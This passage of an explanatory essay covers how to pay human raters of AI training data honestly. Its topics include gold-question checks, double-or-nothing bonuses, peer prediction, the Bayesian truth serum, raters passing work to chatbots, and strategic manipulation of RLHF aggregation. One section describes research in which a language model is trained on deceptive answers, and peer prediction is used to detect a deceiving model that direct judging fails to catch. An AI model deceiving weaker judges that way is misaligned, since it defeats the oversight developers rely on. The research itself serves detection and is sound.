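Liu and colleagues also study how to base pay on these checks. In their model, raters decide how careful to be by weighing the value of the pay against the effort, and the company can't see what they chose. Liu and colleagues compare this company with an ideal one that can observe care and pay for exactly the amount it wants. The real company does worse, and they study how quickly the shortfall shrinks as the number of checks $n$ grows.

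If the company pays a fixed bonus to raters who pass enough checks, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n \log n}$. If it pays an amount for each check passed, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, and Liu and colleagues prove that no other contract achieves a faster rate. Going from 25 checks to 100 would cut the shortfall to roughly 25% of its earlier size with pay per check, and to roughly 42% with the fixed bonus.

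A threshold does worse because raters can relax until they are only just above it, where they still run a real risk of missing the bonus. If they kept up the same level of care, extra checks would soon make a careful rater almost certain of the bonus. Raters who dislike risk need higher pay to accept the chance of missing it, and this extra pay accounts for most of the shortfall. If raters cared only about their average earnings, and the company could set the base pay as low as it liked, pay per check would reach the ideal with a single check.

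Pay per match also keeps every item a separate choice between two tickets. With a threshold, a rater who is sure they have passed or failed has no reason to keep reading. A follow-up by Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, extends the result to other tasks, such as writing model answers. According to the paper, the threshold does have one advantage, which is that it gives the company more control over how much care raters take than pay per match does.

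### Choosing gold questions

The follow-up concludes that a good gold question has a clearly correct answer and looks like an ordinary item. If careful raters disagree on a question, a wrong answer doesn't show that someone was careless. Raters who can spot the gold questions can answer those carefully and guess on the rest.

To find suitable questions cheaply, Liu, Cai and colleagues use an existing reward model and pick the pairs for which its predicted preference is closest to 0% or 100%. Experts can then weed out the bad ones. On most of the six datasets they tried, the reward model agreed with the recorded label on more than 90% of the tenth of pairs it was most certain about. (In one dataset the labels came from GPT-4, not from people.)

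They tested the method by asking 90 people from Prolific to choose the safer response in nine pairs, two of which were checks. Passing both checks earned a bonus worth half the base pay. For 45 people, the checks were gold questions chosen in this way. The other 45 saw the same two pairs with an added line telling them which response to select. People who passed the gold questions got 92.2% of the ordinary items right, compared with 81.1% for those who failed. In the group given the added line, the figures were 90.3% and 83.3%.

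The gold questions separated careful people from careless ones slightly better, by 11 points against 7, but the difference could easily be chance because there were so few people and only seven ordinary items each. The ordinary items also had fairly clear answers. The experiment compared people who passed with people who failed, so it measured how well the checks sort raters, not whether the bonus made anyone more careful.

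If the gold questions are all pairs with an obvious winner, raters can learn to suspect that any easy pair is a check and stop working on the hard ones, where the developer most needs their judgement. Raters can also tell each other which questions recur. Liu, Cai and colleagues cite earlier work on raters who collude against gold questions, and recommend using between a few tens and a hundred gold questions. Random audits seem to be better protection, if the developer can afford a panel.

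### Rewarding an honest "I don't know"

A rater who matches the panel by luck earns the same as one who knew the answer, so a bonus per match encourages people to guess. *Double or Nothing* (Shah and Zhou, 2014) describes a payment rule that makes it worthwhile for raters to admit when they don't know. The developer chooses a threshold $T$, the confidence below which it would rather have no answer. The rater's bonus starts at a small amount. Each correct answer to a gold question multiplies it by $1/T$, each "I'm not sure" leaves it unchanged, and a single wrong answer reduces it to zero.

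In Shah and Zhou's example, $T$ is 50%, and the bonus starts at 10 cents and doubles for each of three gold questions answered correctly, up to 80 cents. For a choice between two answers, the threshold has to be higher, because everyone is at least 50% sure of one of them. With $T$ at 75%, the bonus would start at 33.75 cents and rise to 45, 60 and then 80 cents. A rater who is 90% sure should answer, because answering multiplies the expected bonus by $0.9/0.75 = 1.2$. For a rater who is 60% sure, the multiplier is 0.8, so "I'm not sure" is the better choice.

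Shah and Zhou prove that this is the only incentive-compatible rule that meets a mild condition they call "no-free-lunch": a rater who gets every attempted gold question wrong must earn the minimum. The proof is short enough to follow with two gold questions and a minimum of zero. A rater who is exactly $T$ sure of an answer must gain nothing by either answering or skipping, whatever happened on the other question. In terms of the payment $f$, this means

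$$T\,f(\text{right}) + (1-T)\,f(\text{wrong}) = f(\text{skip}).$$

Suppose the rater got the first question wrong. If they skip the second, every answer they gave is wrong, so $f(\text{skip})$ is zero. The left side must then be zero too, and since no payment can be negative, the rater earns nothing whether the second answer is right or wrong. One mistake therefore always loses the whole bonus. So for a rater with no mistakes so far, $f(\text{wrong})$ is zero, and the equation becomes $f(\text{right}) = f(\text{skip})/T$, which is the multiplication rule.

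Among all incentive-compatible rules, this one also pays the least to people who guess or skip everything. With the 75% threshold, someone who guesses on all three gold questions gets 10 cents on average, and someone who skips them all gets 33.75 cents. If the developer instead added up separate payments for each question, with the same threshold and maximum, these two people would get 40 and 60 cents.

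The payment for skipping every question can't be zero. Shah and Zhou show that people who know nothing would then have a reason to guess, as they did under Wen and colleagues' payment rule. The multiplicative rule keeps this payment as low as possible, but people who skip everything because they honestly don't know the answers still earn the same as people who skip everything because they didn't bother to read.

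It doesn't remove the need for large bonuses either. Suppose three of 60 items are gold questions, and reading makes a rater 90% sure of every answer. Reading everything raises the expected bonus from 42% of the maximum to 73%. To cover 20 cents of effort per item, the maximum bonus has to be more than $39, and a careful rater would lose all of it 27% of the time. Honesty isn't obviously dominant, because an honest answer can lose a bonus that skipping would have preserved. A rater who suspects an early mistake also has little reason to take care over the rest.

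Shah and Zhou tested the rule on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, with nine jobs such as labelling images and transcribing speech. For each job, 35 workers earned a fixed amount per correct answer and could not skip questions, 35 worked under the skip rule, and 35 used a version with several confidence levels. Workers under both new rules made far fewer errors on the questions they attempted, and the total cost was usually similar or lower. Because skipping left fewer answers to combine, Shah and Zhou also took majority votes among 3 to 11 workers on the five multiple-choice jobs. The skip rule still led to fewer errors in most cases, often half as many or less.

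These results don't show that the payment rule caused the improvement. Only the new rule came with a skip button, which might have worked just as well with flat pay. Shah and Zhou call the experiments preliminary. They don't expect people to fully understand a payment rule after a few minutes' work for small sums, and they think moderate changes to the amounts would have made little difference. They expect incentive compatibility to matter more once workers have had time to look for ways to game the rule.

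### Predicting the checker

Every payment in this section rewards agreement with the panel or the answer key, so it rewards honesty only if raters expect the checker to share their view. Suppose a rater is 70% sure that the answer about the two medicines is correct, but knows that the panel uses an outdated guideline and thinks there is a 60% chance the panel will say "incorrect". With 5% of items checked and a bonus of $13.33, reporting "correct" earns 27 cents on average and reporting "incorrect" earns 40, so the rater gains 13 cents by misreporting. The developer can't shrink this gain without weakening the rater's incentive to read, because both are proportional to the bonus.

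The problem is smaller if raters think the panel knows more than they do and can't guess how it will err. Their own opinion is then their best prediction of the panel's. A developer can also audit only questions the panel can answer reliably, and pay no bonus, or the same bonus to everyone, when panel members disagree. A wrong answer key for a gold question does more harm than a mistake in one audit, because every rater who gets that question faces the same bad incentive. Under double or nothing, an honest rater can lose the whole bonus because of one wrong key. Letting raters dispute the key would limit the damage.

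### Passing the work to an AI model

A rater can also earn the bonus by asking a chatbot instead of reading. If this takes 2 cents' worth of effort per item and the chatbot's answers match the panel as often as careful reading does, the rater ends up 18 cents better off. The rater is then reporting what the chatbot produced instead of what they believe after reading, so the report isn't honest.

The evidence on how often crowd workers use AI concerns written answers. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West estimated that 33–46% of Mechanical Turk workers used AI to summarise abstracts. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023) estimated the share at around 30% for a summarising task. It also found that asking workers not to use AI and making it harder to use, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut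 the share by about half.

More recent figures are similar. Stanford's business school describes a survey in which nearly a third of about 800 Prolific participants said they had used language models in some of their survey work. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from online workers, 44 had noticed AI-written ones. The share was 60% among those with more than five years' experience, which suggests that less experienced researchers may have missed some.

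None of these studies measured how often raters let a chatbot choose between two answers. Veselovsky and colleagues warned that their estimate might not apply to tasks that AI is less suited to. AI seems quite well suited to comparing two texts, and a click leaves much less evidence of chatbot use than a paragraph does.

Attention checks don't seem to offer much protection. Of the 44 researchers who had noticed AI-written answers, 31 had taken precautions, and about 19 of those had used attention checks. The researchers most often recognised AI use by its writing style or by unusually fast work, but writing style can't reveal it when raters only click an answer. Velutharambath and colleagues also cite a 2025 finding that AI-generated answers can pass standard quality checks. People fail attention checks too, as the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data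 Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* points out, so a failed check doesn't prove that a chatbot did the work.

Platforms now also monitor how people work. In May 2025, Prolific introduced a check that looks for more than 15 behaviours, such as pasting text and switching tabs. Prolific reports in *Authenticity checks* that 98.7% of the cases it flagged in its own tests were real AI use, and that it wrongly flagged 0.6% of honest cases. Those figures don't measure how much AI use the check misses. The check was designed for open-ended questions, and a rater could avoid it by photographing the screen with a phone. A false alarm could cost an honest rater their income, so a developer should be cautious about closing accounts on such evidence.

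Gold questions chosen by a reward model are especially weak at catching raters who use a chatbot. They are the items the reward model is most certain about and usually gets right, so a chatbot will probably get them right too. A chatbot may also answer consistently when an item appears twice. A rater could then give all the work to a chatbot, pass every check and fill the data with the chatbot's mistakes, which are often what the developer hired people to find. To catch these raters, the developer would need to include some gold questions that current models get wrong and a careful person gets right. Such questions are expensive to find and would need replacing as models improve.

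## What can be done when no answer can be checked?

Some questions cannot be settled by any panel. Suppose raters compare pairs of condolence letters, one formal (A) and one plain (B), and report which they would rather receive. No expert knows the right answer, because the developer is asking about the raters' own preferences. Other questions, such as whether a long research argument is sound, have a right answer, but nobody has the time or knowledge to find it. In both cases, the developer can still compare raters' answers with one another.

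### A bonus for agreement

When no answer can be checked, the simplest way to pay raters by comparing their answers is to pay $1 whenever two of them give the same answer to the same item. Economists call this output agreement. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024), a review of more than 25 payment schemes, traces the idea to a 2004 computer game in which two players described the same picture and scored when their words matched.

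Suppose a rater earns a dollar for matching another rater's choice. If she prefers the plain letter but expects 70% of the others to choose the formal one, choosing the formal letter earns her 70 cents on average and choosing the plain one earns 30, so she does better by misreporting. The same happens with knowledge that few people share. In Lehmann's example, a player who recognises an Iberian lynx does better to write "lynx", because the other player probably won't know the species.

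Output agreement rewards honesty only if each rater, whatever their view, expects most others to share it. It therefore works worst for raters with a minority view, whose disagreement may be the reason the developer asked several raters.

### Paying more for unpopular answers

Peer prediction, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser introduced in 2005, scores raters by how their reports relate statistically to other raters' reports. It relies on people's own views telling them something about what others think. Someone who prefers the plain letter may still expect most people to prefer the formal one, but will usually expect a smaller majority than someone who prefers the formal letter would.

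To put numbers on this, suppose that 10% of raters prefer B in two thirds of the pairs, and 40% prefer B in the remaining third. If we pick a pair of letters and two raters at random, their preferences combine with these probabilities:

| | Other rater prefers A | Other rater prefers B |
|---|---|---|
| Rater prefers A | 66% | 14% |
| Rater prefers B | 14% | 6% |

Overall, 20% of preferences are for B. A rater who prefers B has a 6/20, or 30%, chance of meeting another rater who prefers B. A rater who prefers A has a 14/80, or 17.5%, chance of meeting one who prefers B.

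One version of peer prediction, the *Peer Truth Serum* (2017), still pays only when two reports match, but divides the payment by the popularity of the answer. If $R(a)$ is the share of all reports that give answer $a$, a match on $a$ pays $c/R(a)$ for some constant $c$. Kamble, Marn and colleagues (2016), in *Truth Serums for Massively Crowdsourced Evaluation Tasks*, proposed almost the same rule. With $c$ at 20 cents, a match on A pays 25 cents and a match on B pays $1. If the other rater is honest, the average earnings are:

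| Rater's preference | Report | $1 for any match | Payment divided by popularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | B (honest) | 30 cents | 30 cents |
| B | A | 70 cents | 17.5 cents |
| A | A (honest) | 82.5 cents | 20.6 cents |
| A | B | 17.5 cents | 17.5 cents |

Dividing by popularity makes honesty the better choice for both kinds of rater. With two possible answers, this works whenever holding a view makes it more likely that another rater holds it too.

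Peer prediction gives raters little incentive to read the letters in this example, however. An honest rater earns 22.5 cents per item on average, only 2.5 cents more than one who always clicks A without reading. If reading takes 20 cents' worth of effort, the payments have to be eight times as large to cover it. A match on B then pays $8, and a careful rater earns an average of $1.80 per item, whereas the bonuses for matching a panel came to 53 cents in the earlier example. Peer prediction costs more here because two raters' tastes in condolence letters are only loosely related.

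The correction also depends on A and B meaning the same thing throughout the queue. In ordinary comparison work, the platform shuffles the two answers and the pairs have little in common, so A wins about half the time and dividing by popularity changes nothing. But a rater who reads a pair can often tell which answer other people will like, so the rule has the same flaw as a plain agreement bonus. The platform could calculate popularity separately for similar items, such as pairs of a long and a short answer, but it would have to anticipate every feature that raters might use to guess the majority view.

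Differences in taste cause a more basic problem. Kamble and colleagues give the example of two filmgoers, one who loves action films and one who loves dramas. If the action lover thinks a film is good and the drama lover thinks it is bad, both may conclude that it is an action film and so expect the same opinions from everyone else. Any formula based on other people's reports that pays the action lover to say "good" then also pays the drama lover to say "good", so it cannot keep both honest. Kamble and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that everyone's opinion moves in the same direction as the item changes, which seems reasonable for marking homework but much less so for preferences between chatbot answers.

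### Asking what other people will say

Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, from 2004, has raters answer two questions: which letter they prefer, and what share of the other raters will choose each one. It pays for accurate predictions, and it also pays raters whose own answer turns out to be more common than the group predicted. The score for answer $k$ is

$$\ln\frac{\text{actual share who gave answer } k}{\text{average predicted share for answer } k},$$

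where the average is a geometric mean. In the condolence example, honest raters who prefer B predict 30% for B, and those who prefer A predict 17.5%. With a large crowd, the scores are:

| Share who prefer B | Average prediction for B | Score for saying B | Score for saying A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 21.7% | 0.61 | −0.25 |
| 10% | 18.5% | −0.61 | 0.10 |

A rater who prefers B doesn't know which row applies, but their own preference makes the top row twice as likely as the bottom one. They can expect 0.20 from saying B and −0.13 from saying A. A rater who prefers A thinks the bottom row is three times as likely as the top one, and can expect 0.01 from saying A and −0.31 from saying B. So a rater can report a minority opinion without expecting it to win a majority, because it only has to be more common than people predicted.

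The developer doesn't need to know the table of joint probabilities, because the raters' predictions supply that information. The serum also works on one pair of letters at a time, so it can be used on a mixed queue. But it needs many raters for each item, although later versions work with three or more. It also assumes that all raters start with the same beliefs about how opinions are distributed, and Lehmann points to public datasets in which people's starting beliefs often differ greatly. Finally, the serum is hard to explain because its scoring uses logarithms of geometric means, which a rater with three minutes per task is unlikely to work through.

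### Honesty pays only if others are honest

All these calculations assumed that the other raters were honest. Suppose they always click A because it is quicker, and a match on A still pays 25 cents. A rater who prefers B then earns 25 cents by reporting A and nothing by reporting B. In peer prediction, honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that no rater gains by lying while the others are honest, but it is not a dominant strategy.

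When no answer can be checked, pay can depend only on what raters report. For raters who care only about money, such a rule is strategy-proof, meaning honesty is a rater's best choice whatever the others report, only if a rater's own answer never affects their pay, as with a flat fee. The platform can't see anyone's preferences, so for any given set of reports from the others, a rater who prefers A and one who prefers B face the same two payments. Honesty is best for the first only if A pays at least as much as B, and for the second only if B pays at least as much as A, so the two answers must pay the same.

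Some later mechanisms come closer by scoring several items together. They make honesty the best choice on average as long as the other raters apply the same fixed rule to every item, even if that rule is dishonest. Honesty is still not obviously dominant, because an honest rater matched with someone who disagrees can score less than a dishonest rater who gets lucky.

Deciding whether to be honest is harder for a rater in peer prediction than for one whose pay depends on a pharmacist's check. The pharmacist isn't trying to match the rater, whereas the other raters in peer prediction are also deciding whether to be honest, based on what they expect everyone else to do. Lehmann concludes that peer prediction mechanisms should not replace checking where checking is possible, and adds that even a small chance of a proper check makes honesty the dominant strategy.

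### What happens if everyone gives the same answer?

If every rater always says A, no single rater gains by answering differently. This is called an uninformative equilibrium because the reports contain no information about the items. Always saying A can also pay more than honest reporting. In Miller and colleagues' original mechanism, the organiser knows the joint probabilities, turns each report into a forecast of the other rater's report, and pays for the forecast with a proper scoring rule. With the quadratic rule and a $1 maximum, honest raters in the condolence example average 84 cents, while raters who all say A get 97 cents.

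Newer designs try to make it less attractive for all raters to give the same answer. If the platform calculates popularity from the actual reports, raters who all say A get 20 cents per match, slightly less than the 22.5 cents for honesty. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016) introduces Correlated Agreement. With two answers and positively related opinions, a rater gains a point for matching another rater on the same item and loses a point for matching that rater's answer to a different item. Honest raters match 72% of the time on the same item and 68% of the time on different items, so they average 0.04 points. Raters who always say A match every time in both cases, so they score zero. A mechanism in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (2023) also reduces the payoff from uninformative reports to zero, though such reports remain an equilibrium.

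*Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2016) proves that, for a large class of mechanisms designed without knowledge of the joint probabilities, honesty can never pay strictly more than certain equilibria in which everyone swaps the labels, saying A for B and B for A. Raters are unlikely to agree on such a swap by accident.

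Raters are much more likely to rely on the same shortcut. *Informed Truthfulness* cites earlier work on the risk that people may do better by coordinating on a source the designer didn't intend. Suppose all the raters ask the same chatbot, which prefers the plain letter 20% of the time. They match on every item and earn 40 cents on average when the payment depends on popularity, compared with 22.5 cents for honest reading. Correlated Agreement gives them 0.32 points, compared with 0.04 for honest reading. Both methods measure whether the raters' answers move together from item to item, but not whether the letters or the chatbot caused it. The same problem would arise if all the raters always chose the longer letter.

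### Do people fall into these equilibria?

*Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014) tested this on Amazon Mechanical Turk with nearly 2,000 players. In the game, children visit one of two kinds of house on Halloween, and each secretly receives either M&M's or gummy bears. A clown then asks what they got and pays them based on everyone's claims. One kind of house gives out M&M's 20% of the time and the other 70%, so a child's own candy is evidence about what the others received.

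Groups of three or four played together for 20 or 30 rounds. Players couldn't talk, but after each round they saw a summary of the others' claims. The instructions made clear that any claim was acceptable. The table shows how the games ended under four payment rules.

| Payment rule | Average pay if everyone is honest | Games that settled on fixed claims | Games that settled on honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
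| Everyone claiming M&M's pays the most ($1.50) | $0.91 | about 46% (all M&M's) | 5% |
| Everyone claiming either candy pays $1.50 | $0.98 | 36% (all gummy bears) | under 4% |
| Players gain by breaking a unanimous claim | $0.90 | under 5% (three against one) | none |
| A unanimous claim pays only $0.15 | $0.50 | under 2% | none |

Many players found the most profitable false equilibrium without communicating. When both candies paid the same, they tended to settle on gummy bears, which were slightly more common. The two rules that made a unanimous claim unattractive prevented it but didn't lead to honesty. Over half the players under the third rule chose almost at random, perhaps because the payments were too complicated.

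Gao and colleagues also had 411 people play alone for a flat 90 cents per round. Although honesty earned them nothing extra, two thirds were honest in every round, compared with about 15% of players under the first rule, 20% under the third and 16% under the fourth.

This is the best-known evidence against peer prediction, but the experiment's design favoured flat pay. Players saw their candy on the screen, so honesty took no effort, whereas a rater has to read two letters. The same few people also played together repeatedly and could see a pattern form in one another's reports. A rating platform can match raters at random from a large pool and hide their reports from one another. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) also objects that Gao and colleagues explained only the payments and never told players that honesty was an equilibrium,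 which anyone running a real survey would want to mention. *Informed Truthfulness* mentions another study from 2014 in which uninformative equilibria did not seem to be a problem.

Where effort matters, pay based on other people's reports has done better. Lehmann describes an experiment by Karger and colleagues (2021) with 1,284 Prolific participants and ten forecasting tasks. One group earned more for predicting what a team of expert forecasters would say, another earned more for being right, and a third got a flat fee. Both incentives produced more accurate forecasts than the flat fee, and they didn't differ significantly from each other. But the first group was trying to match experts, whom they probably expected to be accurate, rather than other participants. This is closer to an audit by a panel than to peer prediction. A developer with access to a trusted group could use the same method,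 even for questions the group can't answer with certainty.

Two tests of the Peer Truth Serum, one with students grading each other in a university class and one with online workers, found small but significant improvements in data quality. Lehmann doubts that participants in either test understood the mechanism.

### When pay is not proportional to the score

Peer prediction normally guarantees only that honesty gives the highest average score. That is enough if each point is worth the same amount of money, but platforms often pay a bonus above a threshold or drop the lowest scorers. Under the popularity rule, the highest payment for a single item is $1, for matching on B. An honest rater has a 6% chance of earning it, compared with 20% for a rater who always says B. If the platform rewards only the highest scores, always saying B is the better strategy, even though it lowers the rater's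 average score.

Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, propose a stricter condition. A mechanism is stochastically dominant-truthful if, when the others are honest, honesty gives at least as high a chance as any other strategy of reaching every possible score. For every threshold $t$,

$$\Pr(S_{\text{honest}} \ge t) \;\ge\; \Pr(S_{\text{other}} \ge t).$$

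A rater who prefers higher scores to lower ones then does best by being honest, whether pay rises steadily with the score, jumps at a threshold or depends on letter grades. The rater's attitude to risk doesn't matter, and they don't need to know where the threshold is. But they still have to compare probabilities and trust the other raters to be honest, so the condition is much weaker than obvious dominance.

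Zhang and colleagues show that popularity-scaled pay and the original version of Correlated Agreement both fail the test. One remedy is to turn the score into a chance of winning a fixed prize, as the binarized scoring rule does for stated probabilities. But a single draw covering all of a rater's items makes the result mostly luck. Zhang and colleagues measure this by sensitivity, which is how strongly the average score responds to effort relative to the score's random variation. For a plain agreement score over 100 items, a single draw cuts sensitivity to a tenth of its original value. Splitting the items into groups, with a separate draw for each, restores some of the lost sensitivity.

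Their own mechanism, enforced agreement, doesn't need a draw. The platform decides in advance how many A's and B's each rater's list should contain. If a rater reports too many A's, a computer changes randomly chosen A's to B's until the counts match the target. It then counts how often the adjusted list agrees with another rater's.

Suppose the target for 100 pairs of letters is 80 A's and 20 B's. Under a plain agreement bonus, a rater who always says A would match an honest rater 80 times, while a second honest rater would match only 72 times. Under enforced agreement, the computer changes 20 of the first rater's A's to B's at random. The remaining A's match 64 times and the B's match four times, for a total of 68. An honest rater who reports exactly 80 A's and 20 B's keeps all 72 matches. Saying A too often no longer helps, because the computer chooses which A's to change at random, while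 the rater could have used their judgment.

Zhang and colleagues prove that enforced agreement meets their condition for any target when there are only two possible answers and opinions are positively related. With more answers, honesty still gives the best average score if the platform knows how opinions are related, but enforced agreement can fail to meet their stricter condition.

The proof also assumes that the other raters are honest. If everyone in the condolence example always says A, each adjusted list still has 80 A's and matches 80 times, more than the 72 for honesty. A target of 50 A's and 50 B's would prevent this, but honest reports would then match only about 52 or 53 times, compared with 50 for constant A's, so raters would get very little reward for reading.

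In simulations with 50 raters and 500 tasks, Zhang and colleagues found that enforced agreement with a threshold bonus needed less money to produce a given level of effort than the other methods they tried. Liu and colleagues favoured pay per check over a threshold, probably because the raters in their model dislike risk, while the simulated raters care about average earnings and can't receive negative payments. The simulations used real labels of chemical compounds to set the probabilities, but didn't test how real people respond to the payments.

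### Designs for human feedback

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists output agreement and the Bayesian truth serum among the ways to obtain truthful feedback for RLHF, though neither was designed for it. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan (2025) start instead from the pairwise comparisons that developers collect. In their model, a developer, as the principal, hires raters who choose how much effort to make and whether to report truthfully. The model keeps the assumptions about preferences used in reward modeling, so a result about raters' incentives would apply directly to the training data.

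Manyika and colleagues want a mechanism to have three properties, which their abstract names without giving the formal conditions:

- "Uninformed Equilibrium Incompatibility" presumably means that raters can't settle on reporting without looking at the answers.
- "ω-Bayes-Nash Incentive Compatibility" is a version of the equilibrium condition above, in which honesty is a rater's best response to honest raters. The abstract doesn't explain the ω.
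- "Effort Competitiveness" concerns effort, and presumably requires that careful work pays at least as well as careless work.

They propose a framework called Acyclic Peer Agreement. The name suggests that it relies on consistent preferences, meaning that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should not prefer C to A. In the abstract, they say only that they "hope to prove" that the framework has all three properties. Even if they do, honesty would be an equilibrium, not a dominant strategy.

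### Peer prediction between language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply peer prediction to language models instead of raters. Several models answer the same question, and a separate model, the "expert", estimates how likely one model's answer is before and after seeing another's. The answer that the expert has just seen earns

$$\ln \Pr(\text{target's answer} \mid \text{source's answer}) - \ln \Pr(\text{target's answer}).$$

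If seeing the source's answer raises the expert's estimate from 20% to 30%, the source's reward is $\ln 1.5$, about 0.41. The idea is that a correct answer can help the expert predict even other models' mistakes, while a misleading answer helps less. If all the models share the same starting beliefs, honesty is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives a higher reward. With different starting beliefs, honesty remains approximately an equilibrium if there are enough varied participants and experts.

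In the main training experiment, Qiu and colleagues first trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores, using 120,000 pairs and no answer key. The answers came from four copies of the model, one of which was told to deceive, and the expert had only 135 million parameters. The model recovered most of the accuracy it had lost, but it recovered less when a 7-billion-parameter model judged the answers directly. In a separate test of whether scores could identify deceptive answers, direct judging did worse than random guessing when the deceiving model was 5 to 20 times the judge's size, but peer prediction still worked when the size difference was more than 100-fold.

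These results suggest that developers could use peer prediction to reduce the number of questions they send to raters, but they don't show whether it would keep raters honest. Training adjusts a model towards higher scores whether or not the model represents why honesty scores better, but a rater has to work out the reason or trust someone else's explanation. Raters also get tired, have to spend their own time on careful answers, and can talk to one another. The theorems cover a model that deceives without coordinating with others, and Qiu and colleagues leave collusion largely to future work.

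### Is it enough to tell raters that honesty pays?

Prelec suggested assuring people that they will earn the most by telling the truth, without explaining the Bayesian truth serum to them. Lehmann calls this the "intimidation method" and points out that most experiments on the serum test the assurance rather than the mechanism, since the assurance would work just as well with no mechanism behind it.

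The assurance does have an effect. Weaver and Prelec (2013) asked people which names and terms they recognised, some of which were made up. Paying for each recognised item led people to claim more made-up ones, and the assurance almost entirely removed this bias. In another of their experiments, people gave away 44% of their earnings when the donation was real and said they would give 77% when it was hypothetical. With the assurance, the hypothetical figure fell to 47%. Other results are weaker. In Barrage and Lee (2010), 40% of students voted for a donation when it was real, 81% when it was hypothetical, and 66% when it was hypothetical and they had the assurance. The assurance worked only on women and on people with little experience of such studies, which is discouraging for a platform whose raters answer questions all day. Lehmann finds a small but robust improvement in accuracy across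 the studies he reviews.

People may learn to be honest from their Bayesian truth serum scores. In one of Weaver and Prelec's experiments, participants were not assured that honesty would score best, but they saw their scores after every answer and claimed to recognize fewer made-up items as they went on. In Gao and colleagues' study, however, players responded to their payments by learning to misreport.

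The assurance that honesty pays best is harder to defend for the truth serum than for a proper scoring rule, because it is true only if the other raters are honest and the assumptions about their beliefs hold. Lehmann cites a study in which honest participants did not maximise their expected pay. Raters who compare earnings could discover this and might then stop believing the platform's other promises. A platform could truthfully say that honesty pays best on average if the other raters are honest, provided its assumptions about their beliefs are right.

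Kamble and colleagues tested whether people can see that honesty is the best strategy when the rule is simple. Workers on Mechanical Turk advised a fictional student, Sam, who had to grade an essay A or B and would earn a bonus if a classmate gave the same grade. A small table showed that the bonus was larger for the less popular grade. In one version, Sam expected 20% of essays to get an A, thought this one deserved an A and believed there was a 40% chance that his classmate would agree. An honest A would earn him $2 on average, and a B would earn him 75 cents. Of the 61 workers who saw this rule, 80% correctly advised honesty. The figure was 50% for an older mechanism that took three steps to explain.

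Kamble and colleagues also showed some workers a reversed rule that replaced payments with penalties, which made lying the better choice. With the popularity table, 47% of these workers still advised honesty, so people seem to recommend it partly out of habit. But many also responded to the table, since the share recommending honesty was 33 percentage points higher when honesty was the better choice. With the older mechanism, the difference was only 9 points. A rule that fits in a small table therefore gives raters some chance of checking whether honesty is their best strategy. But the instructions told these workers to assume that everyone else would grade honestly, and real raters would have to decide whether to believe that.

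## What if raters want to steer the model?

A flat fee gives raters no financial reason to lie, but some raters may care about more than money. A nurse who thinks chatbots should always send people to a doctor might mark down a good answer that doesn't, hoping the next model will be more cautious. To encourage her to rate honestly, the developer has to consider how it combines her answers with everyone else's. Voting theorists have studied this problem in elections for decades, and most of the ideas in this section come from their work.

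### Averages reward exaggeration

Suppose three raters each say how long a model's answers should be, on a scale from 1 to 10. Their ideal lengths are 2, 5 and 9, and each wants the result to be as close as possible to their ideal. If they report honestly and the developer takes the average, the result is 5.33. The middle rater can do better by reporting 4, which brings the average to exactly 5.

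The middle rater has to know the other reports to work out what to report, but the other two can exaggerate without that knowledge. The rater who wants 9 pulls the average up by reporting 10, and the one who wants 2 pulls it down by reporting 1. Once the reports are 1, 4 and 10, the average is 5 and nobody can gain by changing their report, even though all three are false.

The median, or middle report, is also 5 if everyone is honest, but with the median nobody gains by lying, so honesty is a dominant strategy for all three raters. The rater who wants 2 can report any number up to 5 without changing the result, and a higher number would only move it further from 2. The same holds in reverse for the rater who wants 9, and the middle rater already gets the setting they want.

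This depends on raters having what economists call single-peaked preferences, meaning that a rater likes a setting less the further it is from their favourite in either direction. Suppose the first rater likes very short answers best and very long ones second, and hates everything in between. Reporting 9 instead of 2 would move the median from 5 to 9, which this rater prefers.

### Steering with clicks

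Most raters compare answers rather than adjusting the model directly. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on combining people's preferences, connects training on such comparisons to the Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how many head-to-head comparisons it wins. Under direct preference optimisation, which trains the model on raters' choices without a separate reward model, answers become more likely in proportion to their Borda scores. This holds only if the developer draws the pairs correctly and the Bradley-Terry formula describes the raters accurately, so it is a rough guide to real systems.

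The Borda count is easy to manipulate. Suppose three raters compare every pair among four answers. Two of them rank the answers A, B, C, D, and the third ranks them B, A, C, D.

| | Wins for A | Wins for B | Wins for C | Wins for D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First two raters | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Third rater, honest | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| **Total** | **8** | **7** | **3** | **0** |
| Third rater, lying | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
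| **Total** | **6** | **7** | **4** | **1** |

The third rater makes B win by falsely preferring C and D to A. Neither lie involves B, and to the developer both look like ordinary differences of taste. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) cites a formal version of this result by Siththaranjan and colleagues, who showed that raters can gain by misreporting because standard RLHF implicitly uses a Borda count.

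The fullest treatment comes from Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. In their model, $k$ raters each compare $n$ pairs of answers. Rater $i$ values answer $a$ to prompt $s$ at

$$r_i(s,a) = \langle \theta_i, \phi(s,a) \rangle,$$

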